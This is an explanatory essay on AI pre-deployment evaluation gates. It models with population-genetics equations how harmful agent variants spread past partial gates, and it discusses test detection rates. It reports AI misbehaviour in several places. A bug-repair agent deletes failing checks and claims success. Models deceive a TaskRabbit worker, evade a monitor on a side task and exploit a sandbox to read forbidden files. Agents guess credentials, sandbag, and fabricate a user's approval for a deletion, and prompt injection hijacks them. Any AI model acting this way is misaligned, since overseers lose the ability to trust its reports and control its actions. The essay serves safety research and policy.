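# Pre-deployment evaluation gates and regulatory arbitrage by less cautious deployers

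## What is an evaluation gate, and what would it have to filter?

Companies that build advanced AI models usually test them before release for abilities that could do serious damage and for behavior that nobody would want in a product. A test is part of an *evaluation gate* if a bad enough result stops or delays the release. A gate has three parts: a test, a threshold that separates passing results from failing ones, and a consequence for failing. A company that publishes a worrying score and releases the model anyway has tested the model but has no gate. Developers can set gates for themselves, and governments can require them by law.

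Many of the systems that companies now release are agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Two firms can build agents that behave quite differently from the same model by training it further on different data and giving it different standing instructions and tools. A *variant* is one such version of an agent, made up of a model and its training, instructions and tools, which other people can copy or modify.

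### One agent at the gate

A hypothetical company has an agent that repairs bugs in customers' software. The agent reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the customer's automated checks and reports back when they pass. Before releasing the agent, the company runs two tests on it.

In the first, engineers tell the agent to break into ten sealed-off practice networks. To find out the most it can do, they remove its training to refuse such requests, give it good tools and allow it many attempts. The company has decided in advance that three break-ins would be too many, and the agent passes because it manages only one.

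In the second test, nobody asks the agent to do anything bad. The engineers give it 200 ordinary repair jobs, some of them close to impossible, and leave the automated checks where it can edit them. A well-behaved agent would sometimes report that it could not fix the bug. In six of the 200 jobs, this agent deletes the check that keeps failing and reports success. The company's limit was two, so the agent fails. The company holds it back, changes the training and puts the new version through both tests again. It could instead have chosen a milder consequence, such as releasing the agent without permission to edit the checks.

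The break-in exercise is a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do at its best. The repair jobs are a *propensity evaluation*, a test of what a model tends to do unprompted. One successful break-in shows that the agent can break in, but two hundred clean repair jobs would not have shown what the agent does on a job unlike any of them.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues drew this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), calling the second kind "alignment evaluation", and expected propensity tests to be harder to build. They pointed out that a model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is poor evidence of how it would act given a real chance to prevent a shutdown. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues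 the wrong goals. A developer who wanted to deploy such a model would need very strong safeguards against misuse and very strong evidence about its propensities.

### Where gates came from

That 2023 paper, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits, was an early blueprint for gates. Its precedents were the safety standards for food, drugs, airliners and cars. Test results would inform decisions about whether to start or continue training a model, whether and how to deploy it, and how tightly to guard it against theft. Developers would test again after any update that might raise the risk. They might also need to test before using a model internally, for instance as a coding assistant for their researchers.

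Some testing of this sort had already begun. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, a small evaluation team, tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without human help. Shevlane and colleagues recount that during the GPT-4 test, the model wrote deceptive messages for the evaluators to send to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

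Developers then wrote gates into their own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By January 2025, METR (formerly ARC Evals) was arguing that such policies focused too heavily on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares pre-deployment testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests suit products that mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. METR still thought pre-deployment testing was likely to be necessary and did not want developers to drop it.

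### Deployed agents as a population

An agent that deletes failing checks is doing bad engineering, but it closes more jobs and reports failure less often. A customer who looks only at the number of closed jobs might well prefer it, and rival firms that study its success might train their own agents in the same way. The agent would then have high *fitness*, which is how fast a variant's share of deployment grows through use, copying and imitation. Fitness doesn't necessarily depend on quality. Modest differences in fitness compound quickly. A variant that starts with 10% of all deployments and grows 20% faster each quarter than everything else will hold about 41% after ten quarters.

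This way of thinking comes from evolutionary biology, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest case for applying it to AI. Dan Hendrycks, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. None of these requires genes or sex. Hendrycks counts reusing training data, imitating a competitor's product and customising an older version as forms of inheritance.

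For models that anyone can download, the record of which model was built from which is partly public. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own. Judging by their public descriptions, models from the same family were far more alike than random pairs were.

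*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same data to track one ability, handling images along with text. Of 1,063 fine-tuned models with this ability (models made by training an existing one further), 1,005 came from a parent that already had it. A single parent accounted for 28.2% of the recorded fine-tuning from one image-handling model to another, and the top three parents for 48.9%.

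So all three conditions hold for open models. But neither study measured conduct, so neither shows whether a tendency to fake success passes from parent to offspring as reliably as the ability to read images, which is the question that matters for a gate.

### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks's conclusion goes well beyond the three conditions. He argues that competition among companies and among militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, because those who decline to use the most effective agents lose to those who use them. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He therefore concludes that the most influential agents will tend to be selfish.

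Hendrycks illustrates the second step with three examples. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes outperform the first. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent that only *appears* useful, like the bug-repair agent, can win customers just as a useful one does. Hendrycks concludes that it is not enough for some developers to build safe agents, because others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

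Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat selection more cautiously, as one of seven risk factors in a world of many interacting agents. They compare training to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. On this account, a gate is one of several selection pressures. They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts.

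The harmful traits they have in mind are dispositions and capabilities. If developers or users keep the agents that do best *relative to others*, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, they may end up favouring dispositions towards spite, deception and aggression. Harmful capabilities can escalate as agents find and exploit one another's weaknesses.

An experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe suggests that selection need not produce selfish behavior. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of AI agents play a repeated game in which cooperating helps the group but disadvantages the individual, and let each new generation inherit the successful strategies of the last. Agents built on Claude kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Agents built on GPT-4 started near 70% and declined, and those built on Gemini often fell below 60%. Although this was a small simulated game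 with models that are now old, the same selection rule gave different results with different models, which is some evidence against the claim that competition alone determines the outcome.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people design AI models and choose which ones to keep, rather than leaving them to reproduce unsupervised. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that the more intelligent planning directs a process, the less it resembles Darwinian selection. They prefer to compare AI development to domestication. Dog breeders select for docility, and AI companies have strong reasons to do the same, so even intense market competition need not favour selfish machines. They agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human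 supervision could be a grave danger.

Hendrycks had anticipated a similar argument and replied that people who nominally choose freely often choose whatever keeps them competitive. He saw little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection when the people doing the selecting are under the same pressure as the systems they select. He conceded that the open question is how intense the selection will be, which depends on the speed of adaptation, the variety of agents and the strength of competition.

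An equation that Hendrycks relies on but does not write out, published by George Price in 1970, helps to locate the disagreement. Let $z$ be the amount of some trait in a variant, say the rate at which it fakes success, and let $w$ be its fitness, counted here as the number of deployed successors it leaves. The change in the population's average from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

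where bars mark averages. The first term is selection: it is positive when variants with more of the trait spread faster. The second is the change between a variant and its successors, weighted by how many successors it has. In textbook biology, random mutation often leaves this second term small. In AI it may be large, because developers rewrite their agents deliberately, and a company that trains the cheating out of each new version can make it negative enough to outweigh the first. Boudry and Friederich are in effect betting on that second term.

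The Hugging Face data show that deliberate changes matter. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which random mutation would not produce. Developers push their models in common directions, but those directions are not especially reassuring. Licences drift from restrictive terms towards permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence, and a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. Thousands of developers are each making the changes that are convenient for them, without the overall plan a breeder would have.

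The dispute continued in 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current cutting-edge techniques fit the breeder scenario, because humans define the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. Yet both sides agree that the thing to watch is who controls reproduction. According to an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want that control to be centralised, "absolute and complete".

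Whether the process counts as Darwinian matters little for judging gates, because the mix of deployed agents will shift towards whatever spreads either way. Whether harmful traits spread depends largely on whether the people choosing the agents can see those traits and suffer the harm themselves. For example, a customer who notices that the bug-repair agent has deleted checks will stop using it, even if no regulator steps in.

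### One submission, many deployments

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that dogs became safe to live with because people kill dogs that attack humans or keep them from breeding. House cats mostly choose their own mates and are only partly domesticated. A gate is meant to filter out dangerous AI agents as people have filtered out dangerous dogs, but its reach may be closer to the limited control people have over cat breeding. It evaluates one submission from one developer, while people live with the agents that all developers deploy. How far a gate can change that mix depends on how many deployers must pass it.

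Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out of scope the risks that depend mainly on wider social, political and economic forces, since testing a model reveals less about them. Much of what decides a failed design's later career lies in that territory. The hypothetical company can keep its cheating agent off the market, but the recipe behind it remains available, and a variant like it can still come into use in four ways:

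- Another developer builds or copies the same design and applies a looser gate, or none.
- A developer launches it from another jurisdiction, where the law does not require the test.
- Someone releases the model's trained parameters openly, and others download and modify it beyond the reach of any test.
- The company that built it uses it internally and never releases it to the public.

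## How much can a gate change the mix of deployed agents if some deployers never face it?

A gate that some developers avoid can still keep some harmful variants out of use. Whether harmful variants then become rarer depends on how many the gate removes and how fast the rest spread. A small mathematical model with invented inputs illustrates how these quantities interact, but it is not a forecast.

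Suppose that every variant is either harmful or safe, and that developers make 100 attempts to release harmful ones. Three numbers determine how many end up in use:

- *Coverage* ($c$) is the share of release attempts that must pass the gate. If $c = 0.7$, 70 of the 100 attempts face it.
- The *detection rate* ($d$) is the probability that the gate blocks a harmful variant submitted to it. If $d = 0.8$, it blocks 56 of the 70.
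- *Displacement* ($r$) is the share of blocked variants, or close equivalents, that developers or users deploy anyway outside the gate. If $r = 0.5$, 28 of the 56 come back this way.

So 28 harmful variants stay out of use and 72 do not. In general the gate removes a fraction $cd(1-r)$ of harmful variants, and the fraction still deployed is

$$1 - cd(1-r).$$

A gate that covers 70% of releases and catches 80% of the harmful ones it tests removes only 28% of all harmful releases if 35% of them go through it. It would remove 56% if harmful releases were as likely as others to go through the gate.

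### Growth against removal

Harmful variants may also spread faster than safe ones, as the bug-repair agent that deletes failing checks might. Suppose they grow $(1+s)$ times as fast where no gate applies, so $s = 0.25$ means 25% faster per round. A round is the time one generation of agents takes to replace the last.

The easiest quantity to follow is the odds of harm, meaning the number of harmful deployments divided by the number of safe ones. (A harmful share of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.) If safe deployments multiply by some factor $G$ in a round, harmful ones multiply by $G(1+s)$ and then lose the fraction that the gate removes. The factor $G$ cancels, and each round multiplies the odds by

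$$W = (1+s)\bigl(1 - cd(1-r)\bigr).$$

Apart from the gate, this is standard population genetics. Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, showed that when two types compete without interbreeding, selection multiplies their ratio by a constant every generation. In the modern form, given by Bürger (2013) in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, the ratio grows as $(1+s)^t$ over $t$ generations.

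Harmful variants lose ground only when $W$ is below 1, which requires

$$cd(1-r) > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

With $s = 0.25$ the right-hand side is 0.2, so the gate must remove more than a fifth of harmful variants every round to keep their share from growing. If harmful variants spread twice as fast as safe ones, it must remove more than half. If $s$ is negative, perhaps because customers notice the damage and leave, harmful variants decline even without a gate, and the gate only speeds up the decline.

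The table keeps coverage at 0.7, detection at 0.8 and $s$ at 0.25, starts from a harmful share of 10%, and varies only displacement.

| Displacement ($r$) | Harmful variants removed per round | $W$ | Harmful share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.55 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 0.76 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.90 | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.04 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 1.18 | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.25 | 51% |

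The same tests, applied to the same developers, nearly eliminate harmful variants in the top row and have no effect in the bottom row. The crossover occurs at a displacement of about 0.64.

In the row for $r = 0.7$, the gate slows the spread of harmful variants but doesn't stop them from eventually taking over. After ten rounds they hold 14% of deployments, compared with 51% without a gate. They reach half of all deployments after about 56 rounds, instead of about ten. If a round lasts three months, the gate delays that point by more than eleven years.

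Because the removal rate is a product, improving its smallest factor usually helps most. In the same row, raising either coverage or detection by ten percentage points leaves $W$ at about 1.01, still above the threshold, while cutting displacement by ten points lowers it to 0.97. This comparison probably understates the benefit of coverage. Displaced variants move to developers outside the gate, and higher coverage leaves fewer of those developers, so it should also reduce displacement.

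These calculations give the share of deployed agents that are harmful, not the number. Haldane noted that his equations involve no assumption about the total size of the population, and the same is true here. In the row for $r = 0.5$, the harmful share falls from 10% to 3.7% over ten rounds, but if total deployment grows more than 2.7-fold in that time, there will be more harmful agents at the end than at the start.

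### How often variants face the gate

The calculation so far generously assumes that every variant goes through the gate again every round. In practice, an agent might pass once and then gain users for years without another test.

The gate's effect depends on how often developers retest relative to how fast variants gain users. If the gate with $r = 0.5$ acts only once, at the first release, it cuts the odds by 28%, but the growth advantage then raises them again. After ten rounds the harmful share is 43%, not much better than the 51% with no gate. Harmful variants still spread if developers test every second round, because the odds rise by a factor of $1.25^2 \times 0.72 = 1.125$ over two rounds.

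Some agents also change without a new release. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that update their own parameters, memory, tools or internal design, and decide for themselves when to do so. A test result for such an agent describes the version tested, and users may soon be running a different one.

### What the gate costs safe variants

Tests will also fail some safe agents, and preparing for a test takes money and time. Let $b$ be the fraction of safe deployment that these burdens remove each round, beyond any slowdown that harmful variants suffer as well. The odds of harm then change by

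$$W = \frac{(1+s)\bigl(1-cd(1-r)\bigr)}{1-b},$$

and the condition for harmful variants to decline becomes

$$cd(1-r) > \frac{s+b}{1+s}.$$

In the case with $r = 0.5$, $W$ was 0.90. If the gate wrongly blocks 10% of the safe variants submitted to it, and coverage and displacement are the same for safe and harmful variants, it removes $0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 3.5\%$ of safe deployment per round. $W$ rises to 0.93, and the harmful share after ten rounds is 5.2% instead of 3.7%, which is tolerable. If the cost of compliance also slows the growth of safe variants by 8% relative to harmful ones, $W$ reaches 1.01 and harmful variants start to spread. With these inputs, the tipping point is $b = 10\%$.

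A cost or delay that is the same for every developer does not change the mix of deployed agents. The harm comes from *compliance asymmetry*, a difference in cost or delay between developers who submit to a gate and those who do not. It is most harmful when safe variants come mainly from developers who submit. How much these developers lose by waiting is an empirical question.

The same sorting can make market shares a misleading estimate of coverage, because $c$ in the equation is the share of *harmful* release attempts that the gate covers. If careful developers accept the gate and careless ones avoid it, a gate might cover 70% of all attempts but only 40% of the harmful ones. At $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, it would then remove 16% of harmful variants per round, below the 20% threshold.

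### Two markets with a leaky border

Up to this point all agents have shared one pool, in which a displaced variant competes for the same users as before. A law that applies in one country creates something closer to two markets. Suppose that every agent sold in the gated market must pass the test in each round, and that nobody tests anything outside it. As a worst case, let everything outside be harmful. (At $s = 0.25$, an ungated population that starts 10% harmful passes 90% in about 20 rounds, so this is where the earlier assumptions lead.)

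Inside the gated market, growth and testing together multiply the odds of harm by $(1+s)(1-d)$. Coverage is complete, so $c$ drops out. Blocked variants leave the market and can return only as imports, so $r$ drops out too. The strength of selection against harmful variants, net of their growth advantage, is

$$k = 1 - (1+s)(1-d).$$

With $s = 0.25$ and $d = 0.8$, $k$ is 0.75. After selection, users replace a fraction $m$ of the agents in the gated market with agents from outside it, for instance by downloading a foreign model.

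Let $q$ be the harmful share at the start of a round. For every unit of deployment, selection leaves the safe part at $1-q$, reduces the harmful part to $q(1-k)$, and so reduces the total to $1-kq$. The safe share therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-kq)$. The inflow then multiplies it by $1-m$. The mix stops changing when the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1-m}{1-kq} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{m}{k}.$$

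If outside agents replace $m = 5\%$ of the gated market each round, the harmful share settles at $m/k = 0.05/0.75$, or about 6.7%. Starting from 10%, it reaches that level in roughly three rounds. Once $m$ is as large as $k$, the inflow outweighs selection whatever the current mix, and the harmful share goes to 100%.

Haldane published this result in 1930, in the sixth paper of his series. He was interested in how a species adapts to a cave or a desert while migrants of the original type keep arriving. He found that if the two types do not interbreed, the immigrant type's share settles at the inflow divided by the strength of selection, and the locally favoured type disappears if selection is weaker than the inflow. Bürger traces migration-selection models in general to that paper and to Wright's *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931).

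In the formula, perfect detection raises $k$ to 1 and lowers the harmful share from 6.7% to 5%, because each round's imports remain. Halving the inflow without changing the tests lowers the share to 3.3%. If the gate detects less than 24% of harmful variants, it cannot prevent them from taking over when the inflow is 5%.

The inflow can also come in surges. Haldane imagined a flood sweeping normal-eyed animals into a cave where most animals are blind. An AI equivalent might be the release of a very popular *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In this simple version, if a surge lifted the harmful share of the gated market to 50%, the share would fall back to about 7% after four rounds, because the balance point does not depend on where the market starts.

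This recovery happens only if imported agents must pass the gate in the round after they arrive. A company that resells a foreign agent might have to submit it for testing, but someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer probably never will. Harmful imports that stay exempt would keep their full growth advantage and eventually fill the market, however good the tests were.

The harmful share inside the gate is lower if some outside agents are harmless. In Wright (1942), *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, the effect of immigration is proportional to how much the local population differs from the one the immigrants come from. If only half of the outside agents are harmful, the harmful share inside settles at about 3.3%. But Wright warned that real immigrants are unlikely to be a random sample of the wider species. Imported agents won't be a random sample either, because users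 import what is popular. If harmful variants are popular, they will make up a larger share of imports than of the outside market.

### Grass on a mine and animals in a sink

Strong local selection can keep neighbouring populations different despite migration, which is somewhat encouraging for gates. LibreTexts' *The Interaction of Selection, Mutation, and Migration*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes sweet vernal grass on and around the Trelogan Mine in North Wales. The grass on the zinc-rich mine waste tolerates zinc, and the grass in the nearby meadow mostly does not, even though seeds and pollen cross between them. Plants without the tolerance cannot grow on the waste, so $k$ is very high there. Where selection is only about as strong as migration, the difference between neighbouring populations largely disappears.

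Pulliam (1988) set out a related idea from ecology in *Sources, Sinks, and Population Regulation*. In a *source* habitat, births exceed deaths, and the surplus animals keep moving to a *sink* habitat, where too few are born to replace those that die. These arrivals maintain the sink's population, so an observer who counted animals only there might think the habitat suited them.

For harmful variants, the ungated market is a source, and the gated market is a sink whenever $k$ is positive, because the variants would dwindle there if the inflow stopped. Finding harmful agents in a gated market is therefore weak evidence that its tests are poor. Pulliam pointed out that the species at a site may depend as much on nearby habitats as on conditions at the site itself. He also showed that most of the population can live in the sink if the source produces a large surplus and the sink is only slightly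 unfavourable. Similarly, a small ungated market could supply most of the harmful agents in use if the gated market's tests select against them only weakly.

A gate also changes the mix of agents in its own market more than it changes the mix worldwide. If the gated market accounts for 70% of world deployment and settles at 6.7% harmful, while the remaining 30% is wholly harmful, then about 35% of all deployed agents are harmful. The gate makes the agents that people in its market use much safer, but it doesn't protect those people from an agent that somebody abroad uses to attack their computers.

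### Harmful variants that arise inside the gate

Harmful agents also arise inside the gated market when developers accidentally make safe agents harmful through an update or a new round of training. Biologists would call this mutation, and Wright observed that recurrent mutation and immigration have the same mathematical form. So the $m/k$ formula still applies, but $m$ is now the fraction of safe variants that turn harmful each round.

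In the earlier single-pool example with $r = 0.5$, $W$ was 0.90, so $k$ was 0.10. If one safe variant in 100 turns harmful each round, the harmful share settles at $0.01/0.10$, or 10%, which is where it started, instead of falling to 3.7%. A gate that only narrowly clears the threshold can do little about new harmful designs, even when developers introduce them rarely.

### Blind spots, shifting advantages and developers who adapt

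The calculation assumes that test errors are independent, so a harmful variant that passes one round is as likely as any other to fail the next. Real tests, however, have blind spots. If the gate always catches four-fifths of harmful designs and never catches the rest, the average detection rate still starts at 0.8, and with $r = 0.5$ the harmful share first falls, from 10% to about 8% after three rounds. By then nearly half of the remaining harmful variants are undetectable, because the gate selects for them much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The odds of these variants grow by 25% a round, and after ten rounds the harmful share is 18%, compared with 3.7% when errors are independent.

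The growth advantage $s$ is unlikely to stay constant either. Hammond and colleagues point to frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a behavior depends on how common it is. Customers might learn to look for deleted checks once enough of them have been harmed. If $s$ falls steadily from 0.25 when harmful variants are rare to zero when they make up half of the market, the harmful share settles at 50% without a gate. The gate with $r = 0.7$, which fails when $s$ is constant, now holds the share just below 10% indefinitely, so a gate too weak to work alone can do a lot of good when customers also defend themselves.

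But $s$ could also rise as harmful variants spread. If many vendors inflate their counts of completed jobs, honest vendors look slow and come under pressure to cheat. A gate that can suppress harmful variants when they make up 10% of deployed agents might then be too weak at 30%, which would be a reason to introduce it early.

Developers who know about the gate will respond to it, which could make it less or more effective. Some will train their agents to pass the test without improving how they behave elsewhere, which lowers $d$. Others will drop a risky design because they expect it to fail. The gate has then worked without blocking anything, so a count of failed submissions would not include this benefit.

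Finally, every harmful variant counts the same in these equations, although one agent may fake test results while another helps somebody disable a power grid. If one harmful variant in 20 causes nearly all the damage, removing 28% of harmful variants could prevent most of the damage or hardly any, depending on which are removed. Displacement could also add to the damage if a variant does more harm outside the gate than it would have done inside.

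### Which of the numbers are known

Detection is the easiest to measure, because researchers can build agents with known faults and count how many the gate catches, though the result applies only to the kinds of fault they thought of. Coverage can be estimated partly from laws and company policies, but the total number of attempts to release an agent is uncertain because nobody keeps a register of them, let alone of the harmful ones. False rejections are harder to count, because when the gate blocks a safe agent, nobody can observe that it would have been safe in use.

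The growth advantage $s$ is much less certain. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers can measure the intensity of selection empirically, but the result typically holds only for a particular population and domain. An estimate for coding agents might be of little use for companion chatbots. The Hugging Face family trees show how many descendants models have, but estimating $s$ would also require data on how the models behave.

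In the two-market version, a regulator could estimate $k$ with a method biologists use to measure natural selection. An exercise in LibreTexts applies it to rock pocket mice on the border between Arizona and Mexico, which have evolved dark fur on a dark lava flow. At a nearby site with paler rock, the gene variant for dark fur has a frequency of 3%, and biologists estimate migration from the lava at about 0.07% per generation. Dividing the migration rate by the frequency gives the strength of selection against dark fur at the paler site, about 2.3% per generation, without the need to observe predation. The regulator would have to sample the agents in use and know how many came from outside. The estimate would also be valid only if the mix had settled down, which may never happen at the current pace of AI development.

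Displacement is the hardest to measure. Observing it directly would require tracking a blocked design and recognising close equivalents when other developers release them. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns how soon others match an ability that one developer has withheld. In the worked example, harmful variants decline if $r$ is below 0.64 and spread if it is above, so even a rough estimate would be very useful.

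## How many harmful variants do the tests catch?

Most of the calculations above assumed that the gate catches 80% of the harmful variants submitted to it. That figure was invented, and a real gate has no single detection rate, because some harmful variants are much easier to catch than others. For example, the bug-repair agent's propensity test allows at most two deleted checks in 200 jobs. An agent that cheats on 3% of jobs in the long run will exceed that limit about 94% of the time. One that cheats on 1% of jobs will exceed it only about 32% of the time, although it would still delete 10,000 checks in a million jobs.

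### Getting a model's best performance

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Weak elicitation produces false passes. If its refusal training had been left in place, the bug-repair agent might have refused all ten break-ins and scored zero. That score would be weak evidence of what a user could do with the agent after getting around the refusals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. For several of its biological-weapons tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed.

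The wording of the instructions also affects the score. In another test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an ordinary job on a Linux computer along with a harmful side task, while a second model monitored it for suspicious behavior. With the best instructions an automated search found, and with extended reasoning off, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task unnoticed in about 22% of attempts. Anthropic attributes much of that result to the search, so a tester using only the standard instructions would have reported a lower rate for the same model.

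Detection rates also depend on how much effort goes into the testing. Anthropic checked its training tasks for loopholes using older models, which missed some that newer models later exploited. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes if they get much more computing time and better instructions. The same test can therefore have quite different detection rates at a company that can afford this work and at one that can't.

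A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic had another model review 800 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and found no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

### Setting the threshold

Anthropic's policy defines two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons.

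Nobody can safely test either ability directly, so Anthropic relies on substitute tests. It counts a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. But on a test of evading the safety screening at DNA-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

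Human judges disagreed as well. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero.

Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed CB-1 and treated it as if it had, so it released the model with filters, access controls and other safeguards. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The 0.80 figure was one input to both decisions but did not settle either.

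Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same two verdicts, partly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Comparing a model with its predecessor is reasonable for a single release, but many modest steps could together cross a threshold without any one looking large. Anthropic partly guarded against this by checking whether Opus 5.5 still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

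### Auditing for behavior that nobody requested

A propensity test needs situations that give a model some reason to misbehave. Anthropic's main audit of Mythos 5.1 drew on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each session, an "investigator" model acted out a scenario with the model under test. The investigator could play the user, make up the results of tool calls, connect the model to a real but isolated computer, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scored the transcript for several dozen kinds of behavior. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model it compared.

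Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task, but more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the testers chose, and this makes it hard to set a fixed limit. A rule requiring each model to do at least as well as its best predecessor would have blocked Mythos 5.1.

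A gate can also find a fault without blocking the variant. In one test, models had to complete tasks on a computer that showed a login screen, but they had no password. Every production Claude model tried to guess or find credentials in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic. Anthropic traced the habit to training tasks that had accidentally rewarded it. It temporarily removed about half of its computer-use tasks from future training but still released the model, so $d$ was zero for this behavior. Any benefit will appear in later models.

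*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so screening the data can't replace testing the finished model.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

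$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. The true rate might be zero, but the trials can't show that. To lower that upper limit to one failure in a million uses, testers would need three million clean trials.

Some of the faults in Fable 5.1 were rare enough that tests could easily miss them. One of Anthropic's outside testing partners found that, in one of thousands of trials, the model had exploited a weakness in its *sandbox*, the sealed-off test environment, to read files that were supposed to be out of reach. If the true rate were one in 5,000, someone running 1,000 trials would miss the fault 82% of the time.

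Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a billion responses would include 100,000 such cases. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of test sessions, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral testing.

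The $3/n$ bound also assumes that the trials are representative of real use. Audit scenarios are deliberately provocative, so a clean record on them is more reassuring than the same record on routine jobs, but it provides no information about situations the testers left out. Anthropic lists several situations that its audit covers thinly, including very long tasks, languages other than English, and tasks impossible to complete without breaking out of the sandbox. Running the same scenarios more often would not fill these gaps.

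### Resubmitting until something passes

If each harmful variant passes with probability 0.2 and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten passes is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

A developer might get a harmful agent through the test without changing its design. The bug-repair agent that cheats on 3% of jobs passes about 6% of the time. If the developer can submit it ten times, with 200 new jobs each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 46%.

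In practice, errors are often not independent. Anthropic tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages could hijack Fable 5.1, making ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. With the extra safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If these successes had been independent, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one, but only ten did, so the weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios. Similarly, ten near-copies of a harmful agent will tend to pass or fail together, and if they always did, the chance that any passed would stay at 0.2. A developer who varies the design between attempts gets closer to the 0.89 chance that independent results would give, and one who also learns from each failure could exceed it.

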